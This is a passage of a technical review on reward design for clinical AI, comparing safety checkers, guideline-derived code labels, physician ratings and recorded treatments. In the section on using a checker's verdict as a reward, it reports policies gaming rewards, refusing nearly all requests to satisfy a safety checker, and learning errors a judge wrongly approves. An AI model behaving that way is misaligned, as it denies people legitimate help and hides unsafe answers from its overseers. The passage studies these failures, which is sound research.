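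Real records don't always cause this many false alarms. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model without special training, reviewed the medicines of 277 patients in north-west England. According to an expert clinician, it flagged every patient who had a problem and wrongly flagged 16.9% of those who didn't. The task and labels were different, so the false alarm rates aren't directly comparable. But the model got all the problems and remedies right for only 46.9% of patients, and errors in applying knowledge to the patient's situation outnumbered factual errors by six to one.

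### If the verdict became the reward

A developer could give a policy a reward of 1 when the checker calls its prescription safe and 0 otherwise. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what GRPO does with an unreliable yes-or-no reward like this. In their model, learning depends on

J = unsafe recall − false-alarm rate.

If p is the probability that the policy gives a bad answer, it changes at the rate

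dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, bad answers die out, though more slowly if J is small. When J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and when J is negative, it gets worse. For Qwen3-8B with the written check, J is 0.88 on the synthetic test but only 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03 on the three sets of real patients.

Even those low figures could be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the checker is equally likely to misjudge any good answer, and equally likely to misjudge any bad one. The checker's errors seem to depend on the patient. If it flags every draft for a woman with five illnesses, the policy learns nothing from her case. A better test would give the checker several prescriptions for one patient, some safe and some not. MedGuardBench doesn't group its cases this way.

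A drug judged "safe" also may not be the best choice, or even work. For the healthy dental patient, ibuprofen and paracetamol would both earn 1, and so might a harmless drug that does nothing for pain. Declining to prescribe anything could be the easiest way to avoid a flag. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes this happening in general safety training, when a policy was rewarded only for a safety checker's approval. The share of responses that another checker, WildGuard, judged safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the developers added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3% and WildGuard still judged 98.1% of responses safe, though a stricter AI judge put that figure at 86.5%. All the training prompts there were harmful requests, which made refusing unusually likely to earn the reward, but a medical policy would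 also need a separate reward for treating the patient's problem.

Training can also push a policy towards errors that the checker misses. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random errors in a reward mostly slow learning, whereas wrong approvals that a policy can learn to trigger may halt its progress or make it collapse. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a safety judge's probabilities and found a milder version of this problem. Harmful answers became rarer overall, but in most runs the judge confidently passed a growing share of those that remained.

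Developers can't identify such answers from the checker's own verdicts, so they need a separate way to measure safety. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) measured it with a rule engine independent of the learned scorer. On this measure, the final medical model scored 86.4%, compared with 65.2% for a version trained with ORPO, a standard method for learning from preference pairs.

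## Guidelines turned into code: generating patient variations and checking answers by rule

To learn preference reversals, a reward model needs many examples in which one patient fact changes the better answer, more than people can write by hand. Twenty yes-or-no facts, such as "takes warfarin" or "is over 65", make 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,576 complete patient profiles. If a doctor needed five minutes to judge one drug for one group of three, judging every group for the 87 drugs in MedGuardBench would take 8,265 hours, about four years of full-time work. This would still leave out patients in whom four facts matter together.

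Most facts don't affect most decisions. If a rule depends on only three of twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient, all 131,072 profiles with the same values for those three get the same label. Clinical guidelines contain many such rules. A developer who turns them into code can generate as many patient profiles as needed and have the code label each one.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned American guidelines into code and used it to generate patient variations. They trained a policy, also called MedGuideX, in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The code supplied the training labels and a rule-based reward, and there was no reward model.

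### From a recommendation to a function

The team started with an open collection of 37,970 guideline documents and kept 841, all from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or PubMed, a database of medical papers. A language model extracted recommendations, dropped those it couldn't express as a condition and an action, and turned the rest into decision trees. It then checked that every branch led to an output and that the guideline supported every variable. Finally, the pipeline compiled each tree into a Python function and tested that it ran and matched the tree. Of 4,750 candidate recommendations, 2,793 became working functions. The pipeline took at most eight recommendations from each document, so it covers only a small part of a long guideline.

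The tramadol rule from MedPIC-Bench makes a small example. The Beers Criteria add that the same patients should avoid the extended-release form. As code:

```python
def tramadol_advice(age, clearance, form):
    if age < 65:
        return "rule does not apply"
    if clearance >= 30:
        return "no change for kidney function"
    if form == "extended-release":
        return "avoid"
    return "reduce the dose"
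```

For a 73-year-old with a clearance of 24 who takes the immediate-release form, the function returns "reduce the dose". A language model can turn those inputs into a factual question and write an explanation that follows the function's branches. Raising the clearance to 52 changes the output to "no change for kidney function", which gives us a counterfactual pair. If we instead raise the age to 80, the output stays the same, which gives us a control.

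The function's outputs are the answer key for the rule-based reward.

The function could also label preference pairs for a reward model. It would rank "reduce the dose" above "keep the usual dose" at a clearance of 24 and below it at 52. Shen and colleagues didn't try this, but it would need little more than the code they already had.

### Choosing which patients to generate

Random sampling would produce mostly easy cases. If ages were drawn uniformly from 20 to 89 and clearances from 10 to 119, only about 6.5% of the generated patients would need a lower dose or a different drug. A policy that never changed a prescription could still be right about all the others.

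The pipeline therefore has two constraints. The first, path coverage, means the questions should test every condition in a tree. For tramadol, some patients must be under 65, some must have low clearance, and some must take the extended-release form. The second, output balancing, keeps default answers, such as "no diagnosis", from dominating the data.

The final set has 4,963 factual questions, fewer than two per function. The tramadol function alone has four possible outputs, so some branches must have no factual question of their own. Balancing can also remove patients who need no action, and a model needs those patients to learn when to withhold a warning.

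### Hiding one fact and changing another

MedGuideX's counterfactual questions are harder than a simple pair because they also hide a fact. Suppose a 73-year-old takes immediate-release tramadol, and the rule's output is "reduce the dose". The question leaves out his kidney function and asks what the output would be if he took the extended-release form. The model has to take three steps:

1. Infer the hidden fact. The rule calls for a lower dose only if his clearance is below 30, so it must be.
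2. Change one fact. He now takes the extended-release form, and his age and kidney function stay the same.
3. Predict the new output, which is "avoid".

Running the functions before and after such changes gave 7,993 cases. The team discarded the 788 in which the output didn't change. After balancing, 5,028 counterfactual questions remained.

Discarding the unchanged cases left these questions without controls. Each question states the original output, and the correct new output always differs from it. If a rule has only two outputs, such as "avoid" and "no restriction", a model that doesn't know the rule can still answer correctly by choosing the other one. Keeping the 788 unchanged cases would have been an easy partial fix, since the code had already labelled them.

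### What the two rewards check

Both rewards give −1 to an answer in the wrong format. For a correctly formatted answer to a factual question, the reward is

r_F = 1 if the final answer matches the function's output, and 0 otherwise.

For a counterfactual question it is

r_CF = H × C × P.

- H is 1 if the model infers the hidden fact that the question's author, the code, actually used.
- C is 1 if the function returns the original output when it runs on the original details and the inferred fact.
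- P is 1 if the final answer matches the new output.

If any of the three is 0, the whole reward is 0. A model that treats the patient's kidneys as healthy but still answers "avoid" gets P right and H wrong, so its reward is 0. The factual reward doesn't detect when a correct answer rests on a mistake about the patient.

C is redundant because the true hidden fact produced the original output, so C is always 1 when H is 1. H can also be too strict. Suppose the patient's clearance is 52, the output is "no change for kidney function", and the question hides which form of tramadol he takes. Both forms fit that output. If his clearance then drops to 24, the answer is "reduce the dose" for one form and "avoid" for the other, so the model can only guess. The paper describes no check that removes such questions. The reward could instead accept any hidden fact that passes C and run the function on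 that fact to get the expected answer, which would avoid penalizing sound reasoning.

### Results

The table gives average accuracy on four medical benchmarks. Every approach starts from the same general model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Approach | Average accuracy (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.29 | – |
| Retrieved guideline passages in the prompt | 54.12 | +1.56 |
| Fine-tuning on raw guideline text | 48.45 | −9.08 |
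| Training with an added AI judge | 56.15 | +5.37 |
| MedGuideX | 58.77 | +10.28 |

The 10.28% gain is relative and amounts to about 5.5 percentage points. It came from training on questions with worked answers. Fine-tuning on the same kind of guideline text in its raw form made the model worse, so the form of the training data clearly mattered.

The AI-judge version started from the same SFT model as MedGuideX and kept the same rule-based reward, but added a score from a judge that read a retrieved guideline recommendation and scored whether the policy's reasoning agreed with it. Adding this score lowered accuracy, perhaps because the retrieval step, which often relied on shared words, sometimes found the wrong recommendation. Since both versions used the rule-based reward, the result doesn't show that this reward works better than a judge alone.

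Shen and colleagues also compared combinations of training data. An equal mix of factual and counterfactual questions worked best for SFT, but factual questions alone worked best for reinforcement learning. The final model was trained this way, with SFT followed by GRPO, which raised accuracy by 8.7 points on MedCaseReasoning, a set of published case reports, and by 6.9 points on MedQA, a set of exam questions.

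So the final model was trained without the more demanding reward, r_CF. Its reinforcement learning checked only the final answer, so, as with the CT scan, the model could skip a necessary check without losing reward if its answer was right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about drug decisions.

The team suspects that factual questions led to better scores because they resemble the benchmarks more closely. Questions with no determinate answer could also have weakened the counterfactual reward. Either way, the benchmarks are a poor basis for rejecting that reward. The three besides MedQA ask for a diagnosis, based respectively on case reports, hospital records of four abdominal diseases, and emergency department notes. None of the four benchmarks presents the same patient again with one fact changed, so a model could improve on all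 of them and still fail to drop the tramadol warning at a clearance of 52.

The team also used MedCaseReasoning and MedQA to choose the checkpoint, so the other two benchmarks are a cleaner test. On those two, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.2% for the abdominal cases and from 25.7% to 28.7% for the emergency cases.

Two physicians compared MedGuideX's explanations with GPT-5's on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred MedGuideX's for completeness, by 36 judgements to 3, and for faithfulness to the case, by 17 to 3 with 20 ties. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that MedGuideX's advice would change with the patient.

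*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) turns 2,274 guidelines into trees and patient cases, and tests whether models reproduce the guideline's decision path. A test built from such trees would come closer to measuring sensitivity to patient facts, but it would also need paired cases, as in MedPIC-Bench.

### When two rules disagree

Each MedGuideX function applies one recommendation. A patient with several illnesses may meet the conditions of several functions, and the pipeline has no way to resolve conflicts between their outputs.

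Such conflicts are common. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, translated 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors into logic and used a solver to compare the rules. They found 37 pairs of rules that gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients. Another 2,442 pairs conflicted only in patients who met both rules' conditions. For example, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for a patient with diabetes and an eGFR of 30 to 45, and another forbids it for a patient with symptoms of low blood pressure. The solver can find a patient who meets both conditions, but it can't determine whether protecting the kidneys matters more than preventing fainting.

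*Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that stores guideline rules as a graph linking drugs to illnesses, risks, monitoring and alternatives. For each patient, ATLAS removes the links that don't apply and marks a link as unresolved if it depends on a missing fact. It then asks about the missing facts, starting with those that are most dangerous not to know. If the remaining rules conflict about a drug, ATLAS follows a fixed order of priority in which "avoid" overrides "use with caution", which overrides "recommend".

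In one example, an older adult with high blood pressure asks what to take for chronic knee pain. The request doesn't mention kidney disease, so it's unclear whether the link between ibuprofen and kidney damage matters for this patient, and ATLAS asks about it. The patient has chronic kidney disease, so ATLAS moves ibuprofen to the list of drugs to avoid and recommends paracetamol.

The "policy" in the paper's title is a table of rules for running the consultation, with no learned parameters. To write it, the researchers ran cooperating agents on 39 development cases, once under each of three limits on review rounds, and extracted recurring steps from the 117 records. ATLAS uses no reward model and calls no outside language model when it answers. Its graph could label training data, but the researchers didn't test that.

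On 201 invented patients with several illnesses and complete profiles, ATLAS got the whole decision right for 92.0%, including the recommended drug, the drugs to avoid, the cautions and the alternatives. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 38.3%. Without the patient-specific graph, ATLAS scored 19.9% and made an unsafe recommendation in 51.7% of cases. However, the answer key also came from guidelines, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having them in structured form from the benefit of ATLAS's design. For patients with a single disease, ATLAS led Gemini by only 1.5 points. In 76 other cases, where important facts were hidden and three questions were allowed, ATLAS was completely right 23.7% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the next best system.

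The priority order favours warnings. ATLAS found every drug that the 201 patients should avoid, but its F1 score for that list was 91.6, compared with 97.8 for Gemini, so it must have listed more drugs unnecessarily. The order can also override exceptions. Unless the falls rule itself includes the exception for severe pain, the MedPIC-Bench patient with a history of falls and a newly broken rib would not get the opioid, because "avoid" takes priority.

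Three clinicians reviewed 40 cases without knowing which system wrote each answer. They preferred ATLAS in 28 cases and Gemini in 5. By majority vote, they flagged one ATLAS answer and two Gemini answers as potentially unsafe. Forty cases are too few to conclude much about rare harms.

### Mistranslated and outdated rules

Code follows a rule more reliably than a language model does. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B extract the patient's details and let code run the guideline. On one benchmark, this reached the guideline's conclusion 96.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to the same model. But code follows a wrong rule just as reliably, so accuracy depends heavily on translating the guideline into code correctly.

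Language models still make many errors when translating guidelines into rules. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert British cancer guidelines. Three clinicians judged only about 55% of the lung cancer translations fully correct. The model rarely invented content, but more often left something out, such as the word "urgent".

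Xie and Du report a better figure, with 80.1% of 565 rules translated exactly. In 63 of the 111 errors they analysed, the rule had lost its context. For instance, a recommendation from a section on type 2 diabetes might lose the condition that the patient has diabetes, and so apply to everyone. Rewards based on such a rule would train a policy to ignore the fact that should limit the advice. Generating more patients wouldn't help, because the same faulty rule would label every one of them.

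In MedGuideX, a language model checks each tree against the guideline, and code checks each function against its tree. The second check can't detect errors in the tree itself, and Shen and colleagues don't report that clinicians reviewed the functions. If the error rate were 19.9%, as in Xie and Du's sample, about 550 of the 2,793 functions would be wrong, though MedGuideX's filters may have kept the rate lower. Lu and colleagues had coding assistants draft their rules, then tested the code on guideline examples and reviewed it themselves. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert review is still necessary.

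A correct rule can still give the wrong answer if the patient's details are incomplete. In Gupta and colleagues' system, any fact missing from the input counts as false, so a patient with unrecorded kidney disease gets the advice meant for people with healthy kidneys. ATLAS treats missing facts as unknown, which is safer.

Rules also go out of date, but code is easier to update than labels written by hand. If a new edition of a guideline moves a threshold from 30 to 45, a developer can change one number and relabel every generated patient in minutes. Developers must then retrain a policy such as MedGuideX, while ATLAS can use the new rule at once. Someone still has to notice the change. When several documents cover the same disease and population, MedGuideX's pipeline keeps the most recent one, but that may also be old. ATLAS's tests, published in August 2026, used the American Diabetes Association's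 2025 standards, although the 2026 edition was already out.

### Leaving room for the patient's choice

A function that returns one answer doesn't account for what the patient wants. Two people with the same age, kidney function and pain may reasonably choose differently if one fears drowsiness more than pain. *2023 AGS Update on Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use in Older Adults* (2023) recommends that doctors use the Beers Criteria judiciously, as an aid to shared decisions. A reward of 1 or 0 for following a rule allows much less judgment.

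Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, chose not to reward adherence to guidelines. They did so because doctors often depart from guidelines and several plans may be defensible for one patient, depending partly on preferences and feasibility. MedGuideX and ATLAS do little to address either issue. ATLAS records a treatment goal, but its patient description has no separate field for preferences.

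Code can allow more than one answer. In the system that Lu and colleagues built, the rules can return several permitted treatments, and the language model chooses among them. A reward could allow the same choice by giving full marks to any permitted option and none to the rest. For a patient on warfarin, for example, the rules would exclude ibuprofen, and the model would earn the same reward for recommending paracetamol or physiotherapy.

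## Where the labels come from: physicians' ratings and recorded treatment

Clinical guidelines leave many decisions open, so developers can't get every label from them. They can instead ask physicians to judge answers, or look up what a patient's own doctors did.

Suppose someone asks what to take for toothache and gives no medical history. Ten physicians compare an answer recommending ibuprofen with one recommending paracetamol. Seven picture a healthy adult and choose ibuprofen, and three picture an older person with weak kidneys and choose paracetamol. The Bradley–Terry loss on these labels is lowest when the reward model scores ibuprofen higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all ten had pictured the healthy adult and three had clicked the wrong button.

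Adding labellers would outvote the wrong clicks, but it wouldn't tell the model whether the person asking has kidney disease. Majority voting hides this problem. If three physicians are drawn from a large group that is split the same way, and the majority decides, ibuprofen wins 78% of the time. The gap then grows to about 1.3, although nobody has learned anything more about the patient.

### HealthBench and its grader

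OpenAI released HealthBench, a widely used test of health advice, in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations in which a member of the public or a health professional consults an AI model, and the model under test writes the next reply. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading the reply, each worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending an emergency to hospital.

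*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of these conversations to grade Google's AI Overviews. The median conversation had 12 criteria. Physicians had written 85% of all the criteria to fit individual conversations, and the rest came from a set of 34 that many conversations share.

GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets each criterion. To check its judgements, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Every case uses one of the 34 criteria shared across conversations. The check therefore gives no direct evidence of how well GPT-4.1 grades criteria specific to a single conversation, such as "advises against ibuprofen because the user takes warfarin".

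The grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". OpenAI concluded that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports a score of 0.707 from a rerun on 3,000 cases.

Disagreement among the physicians limits how high any grader can score, as Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) argue in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, but the limit is well above GPT-4.1's 0.709. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and 77.0% of their labels are "met". If every case had two graders, one physician's labels would score about 0.68 against another's, while the best possible grader would score about 0.86. So GPT-4.1 does about as well as one more physician and still has a good deal of room to improve.

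Agreement was similar in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test, where pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements. On 52 cases that overlap with OpenAI's check, AI graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the original physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

### What divides the physicians

A split on 22.5% of cases is considerable, since two physicians labeling at random, each marking 77% of cases "met", would split on only about 35%.

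Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in the labels comes from each source. The physician's general strictness accounts for 2.4% and the choice of criterion for 15.8%, which leaves 81.8% unexplained. Part of that 81.8% is legitimate variation rather than disagreement, because some replies meet a criterion and others don't. A rough calculation from the 22.5% figure suggests that about 60 of the 81.8 points come from physicians giving the same reply different labels, and about 20 from differences between replies.

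Disagreement among the physicians is hard to predict. The choice of criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the statistical model. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A model given a numerical summary of the full text of each case did no better than chance at predicting whether physicians would disagree.

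Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about whether a reply should seek more context, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about borderline ones. This pattern arises partly because the researchers measured a reply's quality from the same labels.

Missing information had the clearest effect. For part of the data, a separate group of physicians had already marked whether each conversation involved uncertainty, and of what kind:

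| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2 |
| Only uncertainty that more information would not resolve | 2,376 | 13.4 |
| Some that more information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0 |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when a fact was missing or the question was ambiguous, and no more than usual when medicine had no firm answer. This fits the toothache example, but it doesn't prove that the physicians pictured different patients. They may have pictured the same patient and disagreed about whether the reply should have asked for more details. The categories also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling in the missing facts would probably leave most of it.

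The data can't show how one-sided most of these disagreements are, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Suppose 80% of physicians would say that a reply meets a criterion. Two physicians chosen at random would disagree 32% of the time, and each disagreement would look like an even split. Both would say "not met" 4% of the time. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreements may come from physicians who would have answered differently on another day.

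### Two groups of physicians in China

With larger groups, researchers can compare one group of physicians with another. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese test of 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two groups, one of 90 physicians who were mostly residents and one of 45 who were mostly more senior, graded the same answers from 11 models to 250 cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. It was often low for answers that were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as a limit on a medicine or when to seek emergency care.

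The table compares three AI graders with each group.

| Grader | Macro-F1, mostly residents | Macro-F1, mostly senior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' labels | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The trained grader agreed with each group better than the groups agreed with each other. It could do this without better medical judgement, because a model trained on many physicians' labels can learn what the labels have in common without copying each physician's quirks. The test used answers from models absent from the training data, but apparently not new cases, so it is less certain how well the grader would do with unfamiliar patients and criteria.

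GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians, judging that 36.9% of the criteria were met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. A uniformly strict grader does little harm when it ranks answers to the same question. It does more harm if it is strict mainly about one kind of criterion, such as warnings that an answer implies but doesn't state.

Zheng and colleagues also had physicians answer 285 of the cases themselves, and those answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Physicians may leave out what they consider obvious, or the criteria may include more than a good answer needs. Either way, a reward model trained on the criteria would favour different answers from one trained to prefer what physicians write.

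### When the preferred answer isn't the safer one

Physicians also disagree when they compare two answers. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three physicians relabel each of 7,034 medical preference pairs from general chatbot data. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, so any two agreed about 70% of the time. Individual physicians matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, so labels from the public are a poor substitute for physicians' labels. The paper used the majority choice as the training label, which treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one.

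A comparison also can't show whether the winner is safe. If one answer recommends a dangerous dose and the other a more dangerous one, the first should win. MOOVE, an evaluation platform run by clinicians, addresses this by adding ratings. Clinicians choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and also rate each answer from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. A rating of −1 or −2 means the answer is misleading, unsafe or otherwise inadequate.

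*I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, a workshop paper by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, analysed 18,685 comparisons by 736 clinicians and found that models clinicians often preferred could still have high rates of unsafe or inaccurate answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger analysis, covering 26,804 comparisons. There, the model clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS-120B, received a harmlessness rating of −1 or below 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates aren't directly comparable, however, because the models answered different mixes of questions.

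The larger analysis looks at whether the winner had a higher harmlessness rating than the loser in about 5,160 comparisons. It doesn't count how often an answer rated unsafe won. The winner was rated safer in 54% of comparisons, equally safe in 42% and less safe in 4%. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but most of the 46% in which the winner wasn't rated safer were ties. When clinicians rated one answer safer, they chose it about 93% of the time. The same clinician gave both the ratings and the preference, which probably made them more consistent.

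Ties are the bigger problem for a reward model. When two answers are equally safe, clinicians choose between them on other qualities, and the model learns to reward those too. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call these surface features, though the term fits completeness less well, since a complete answer may be the one that mentions the patient's kidneys. But a reward model that simply learned to score longer answers higher would do so for every patient.

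### Using the treatment a patient received

A patient's record avoids some of these problems because the doctor who chose the treatment was responsible for a real patient, with all of that patient's illnesses.

Chen and colleagues used the records of 950 adults with colon cancer at the University of California, San Francisco, rather than reward adherence to guidelines. From each record, they extracted the patient's first treatment plan and the oncologist's documented reasons for it. The policy starts with a one-line summary of the patient, can request further facts from the record over several turns, and then has to recommend a first treatment.

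An AI judge compares the whole process with the oncologist's plan and reasons, which the policy never sees. It gives three scores from 0 to 5: one for gathering the right information, one for the treatment and one for reasoning that connects the two. The reward is

r = (information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2F − 0.4U,

where F is 1 if any request was in the wrong format and U is 1 if the policy ran out of turns before recommending anything. A recommendation that differs from the record but is clinically equivalent can still get most of the treatment marks.

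Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and with GDPO, a variant that compares each score separately before combining them. Under GRPO, scores of 5, 1 and 4 earn the same reward as scores of 2, 5 and 3, so the reward doesn't distinguish good questions followed by the wrong treatment from poor questions followed by the right one. The table gives average results for 142 patients who weren't in the training data.

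| Model | Information | Treatment | Reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 0.339 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 0.571 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GDPO | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 0.512 |

Training clearly helped, most of all with the treatment. The GDPO model's lead over GPT-5.2 is less impressive than it looks, because roughly two-thirds of the difference in reward comes from the penalty for running out of turns. GPT-5.2 ran out in about 17% of attempts and the GDPO model in about 1%.

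Four oncologists worked through 34 of the cases under the same rules. They averaged 0.573, compared with 0.600 for the GDPO model. Their treatment score was 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the model. The treatment score measures agreement with what another oncologist did, so this difference doesn't show that the model chooses better treatments. The oncologists may have preferred other reasonable plans, or the interface may have kept them from learning what they needed. When someone requests a fact that isn't in the record, the system returns the nearest available entry instead of reporting that the fact is missing.

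The model may have scored higher partly because it had learned this hospital's habits. Grading each recommendation against another patient's record could test this. If the treatment score barely fell, the model would mostly have learned the usual treatment for colon cancer and little about individual patients.

Records also don't contain counterfactual pairs. They show what a doctor prescribed for a patient with failing kidneys, but not what the same doctor would have prescribed if the kidneys had been healthy. A developer can look for a similar patient with healthy kidneys, but that patient will differ in other ways and may have had a different doctor. Chen and colleagues note the same difficulty in comparing oncologists, since each treated different patients.

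And a recorded decision can be wrong, since doctors often overlook a patient's circumstances, as the study with unannounced actors found.

### Using what happened next

A developer might hope to catch bad decisions by looking at what happened to the patient afterwards. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) splits records of hospital admissions at a random point. The policy receives only the events before the split. A second model receives the whole record and writes a question, a reference answer that cites at least one later event, and a rubric for grading the policy's answer. For instance, the question could be whether to change a patient's dose of the antibiotic vancomycin because of kidney function, and the later record would show whether the team changed it.

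But later events mostly show what the team did next, not whether it was right. If the team lowered the dose and the patient recovered, the patient might have recovered on the old dose too. Nagar and colleagues tried to keep only successful care by leaving out every admission followed by death or readmission within two years. This removes some bad decisions, but also good decisions about very sick people.

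Outcomes are hard to use as labels. Suppose, for example, that a hospital gives 100 cancer patients a strong treatment and another 100 a gentle one, and doctors mostly choose the gentle one for frail patients.

| Treatment | Deaths among fit patients | Deaths among frail patients | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 18 of 100 |
| Gentle | 2 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 34 of 100 |

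The gentle treatment works as well as the strong one for fit patients and better for frail ones, but its overall death rate is nearly twice as high because most of the people who received it were frail. A reward based on survival alone would therefore favour the strong treatment for everyone. Comparing patients of similar frailty solves the problem only if their frailty was recorded, and doctors often notice frailty without writing it down.

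Leaving out the patients who died doesn't solve the problem either. The data would then include 90 of the 100 fit patients but only 58 of the 100 frail ones, so the policy would learn less about the people for whom the choice matters most. The ten frail patients who survived the strong treatment would also remain as examples to imitate.

The final 8-billion-parameter model in *CLR-voyance* scored 84.9% on the study's own test, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score only from 75.3% to 78.0%. The rest of the gain came from merging the trained model's weights with those of the original.

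Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors compared the model's answers with GPT-5's. The surgeons preferred the model's answers in 85.6% of comparisons, and the family doctors did in 48.0%. The model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons valued the thoroughness, while the family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer unnecessary tests. The physicians also noticed that the model gave too little weight to advanced age and sometimes suggested a new drug without mentioning those the patient already took. So even a rubric based on one patient's later care doesn't ensure that the model uses the patient facts that matter.

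### Decisions with more than one good answer

Some decisions have several acceptable answers, and even a perfect record of good care would show only one of them. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short hospital cases in which guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to differ. In one, a 72-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Two days after doctors sealed her bleeding stomach ulcer, she wants to go home. Restarting apixaban could make the ulcer bleed again, but waiting could allow a stroke.

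Six models answered each case five times. None was a reward model, and all are now old. They split three to three on whether to restart apixaban and on whether to discharge a man whose kidney test had worsened slightly. They split four to two on whether to give a blood transfusion, and five to one on whether to give a temporary substitute for a blood thinner before a procedure. Some models also changed their recommendation in two of the five attempts.

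If the woman's doctor restarted apixaban and the reward was 1 for matching the record and 0 otherwise, half the models would score 0 for a choice that many doctors would make. More facts might settle some of these cases, as Landon and colleagues suggest. Others depend on whether the patient fears a stroke or another bleed more. Physicians often disagree even about which values a choice promotes or violates. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether each option in 50 cases promoted, violated or didn't affect particular values, and pairs of them agreed 59.0% of the time.

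If labellers can call a tie, preference data can record that neither answer is better. When a tie counts as half a win for each answer, equal scores fit that label best, so the reward model learns to favour neither.

### What a label should record

Most preference data keep only the winner. *GAPS* (2025) makes a related criticism of HealthBench, whose criteria carry no stated reason for their weight and no link to medical evidence. A more useful label for the ibuprofen and paracetamol answers might look like this:

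| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Better answer, or a tie | Paracetamol |
| Patient fact that decided it | Takes warfarin |
| Change that would reverse it | No warfarin |
| Facts the labeller assumed | Normal liver function |
| Safety of each answer | Ibuprofen unsafe, paracetamol safe |
| Each labeller's choice | Paracetamol 3, ibuprofen 0 |
| Source and date | Drug interaction reference, 2026 edition |

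If physicians recorded what they assumed about the patient, a developer could tell whether two of them disagreed about medicine or had pictured different patients. In the second case, the developer could add the missing fact to the profile and ask again. Separate safety ratings would identify pairs in which both answers are dangerous. Keeping every vote would let the reward model learn a smaller gap between the two answers' scores when physicians split two to one than when they all agree.

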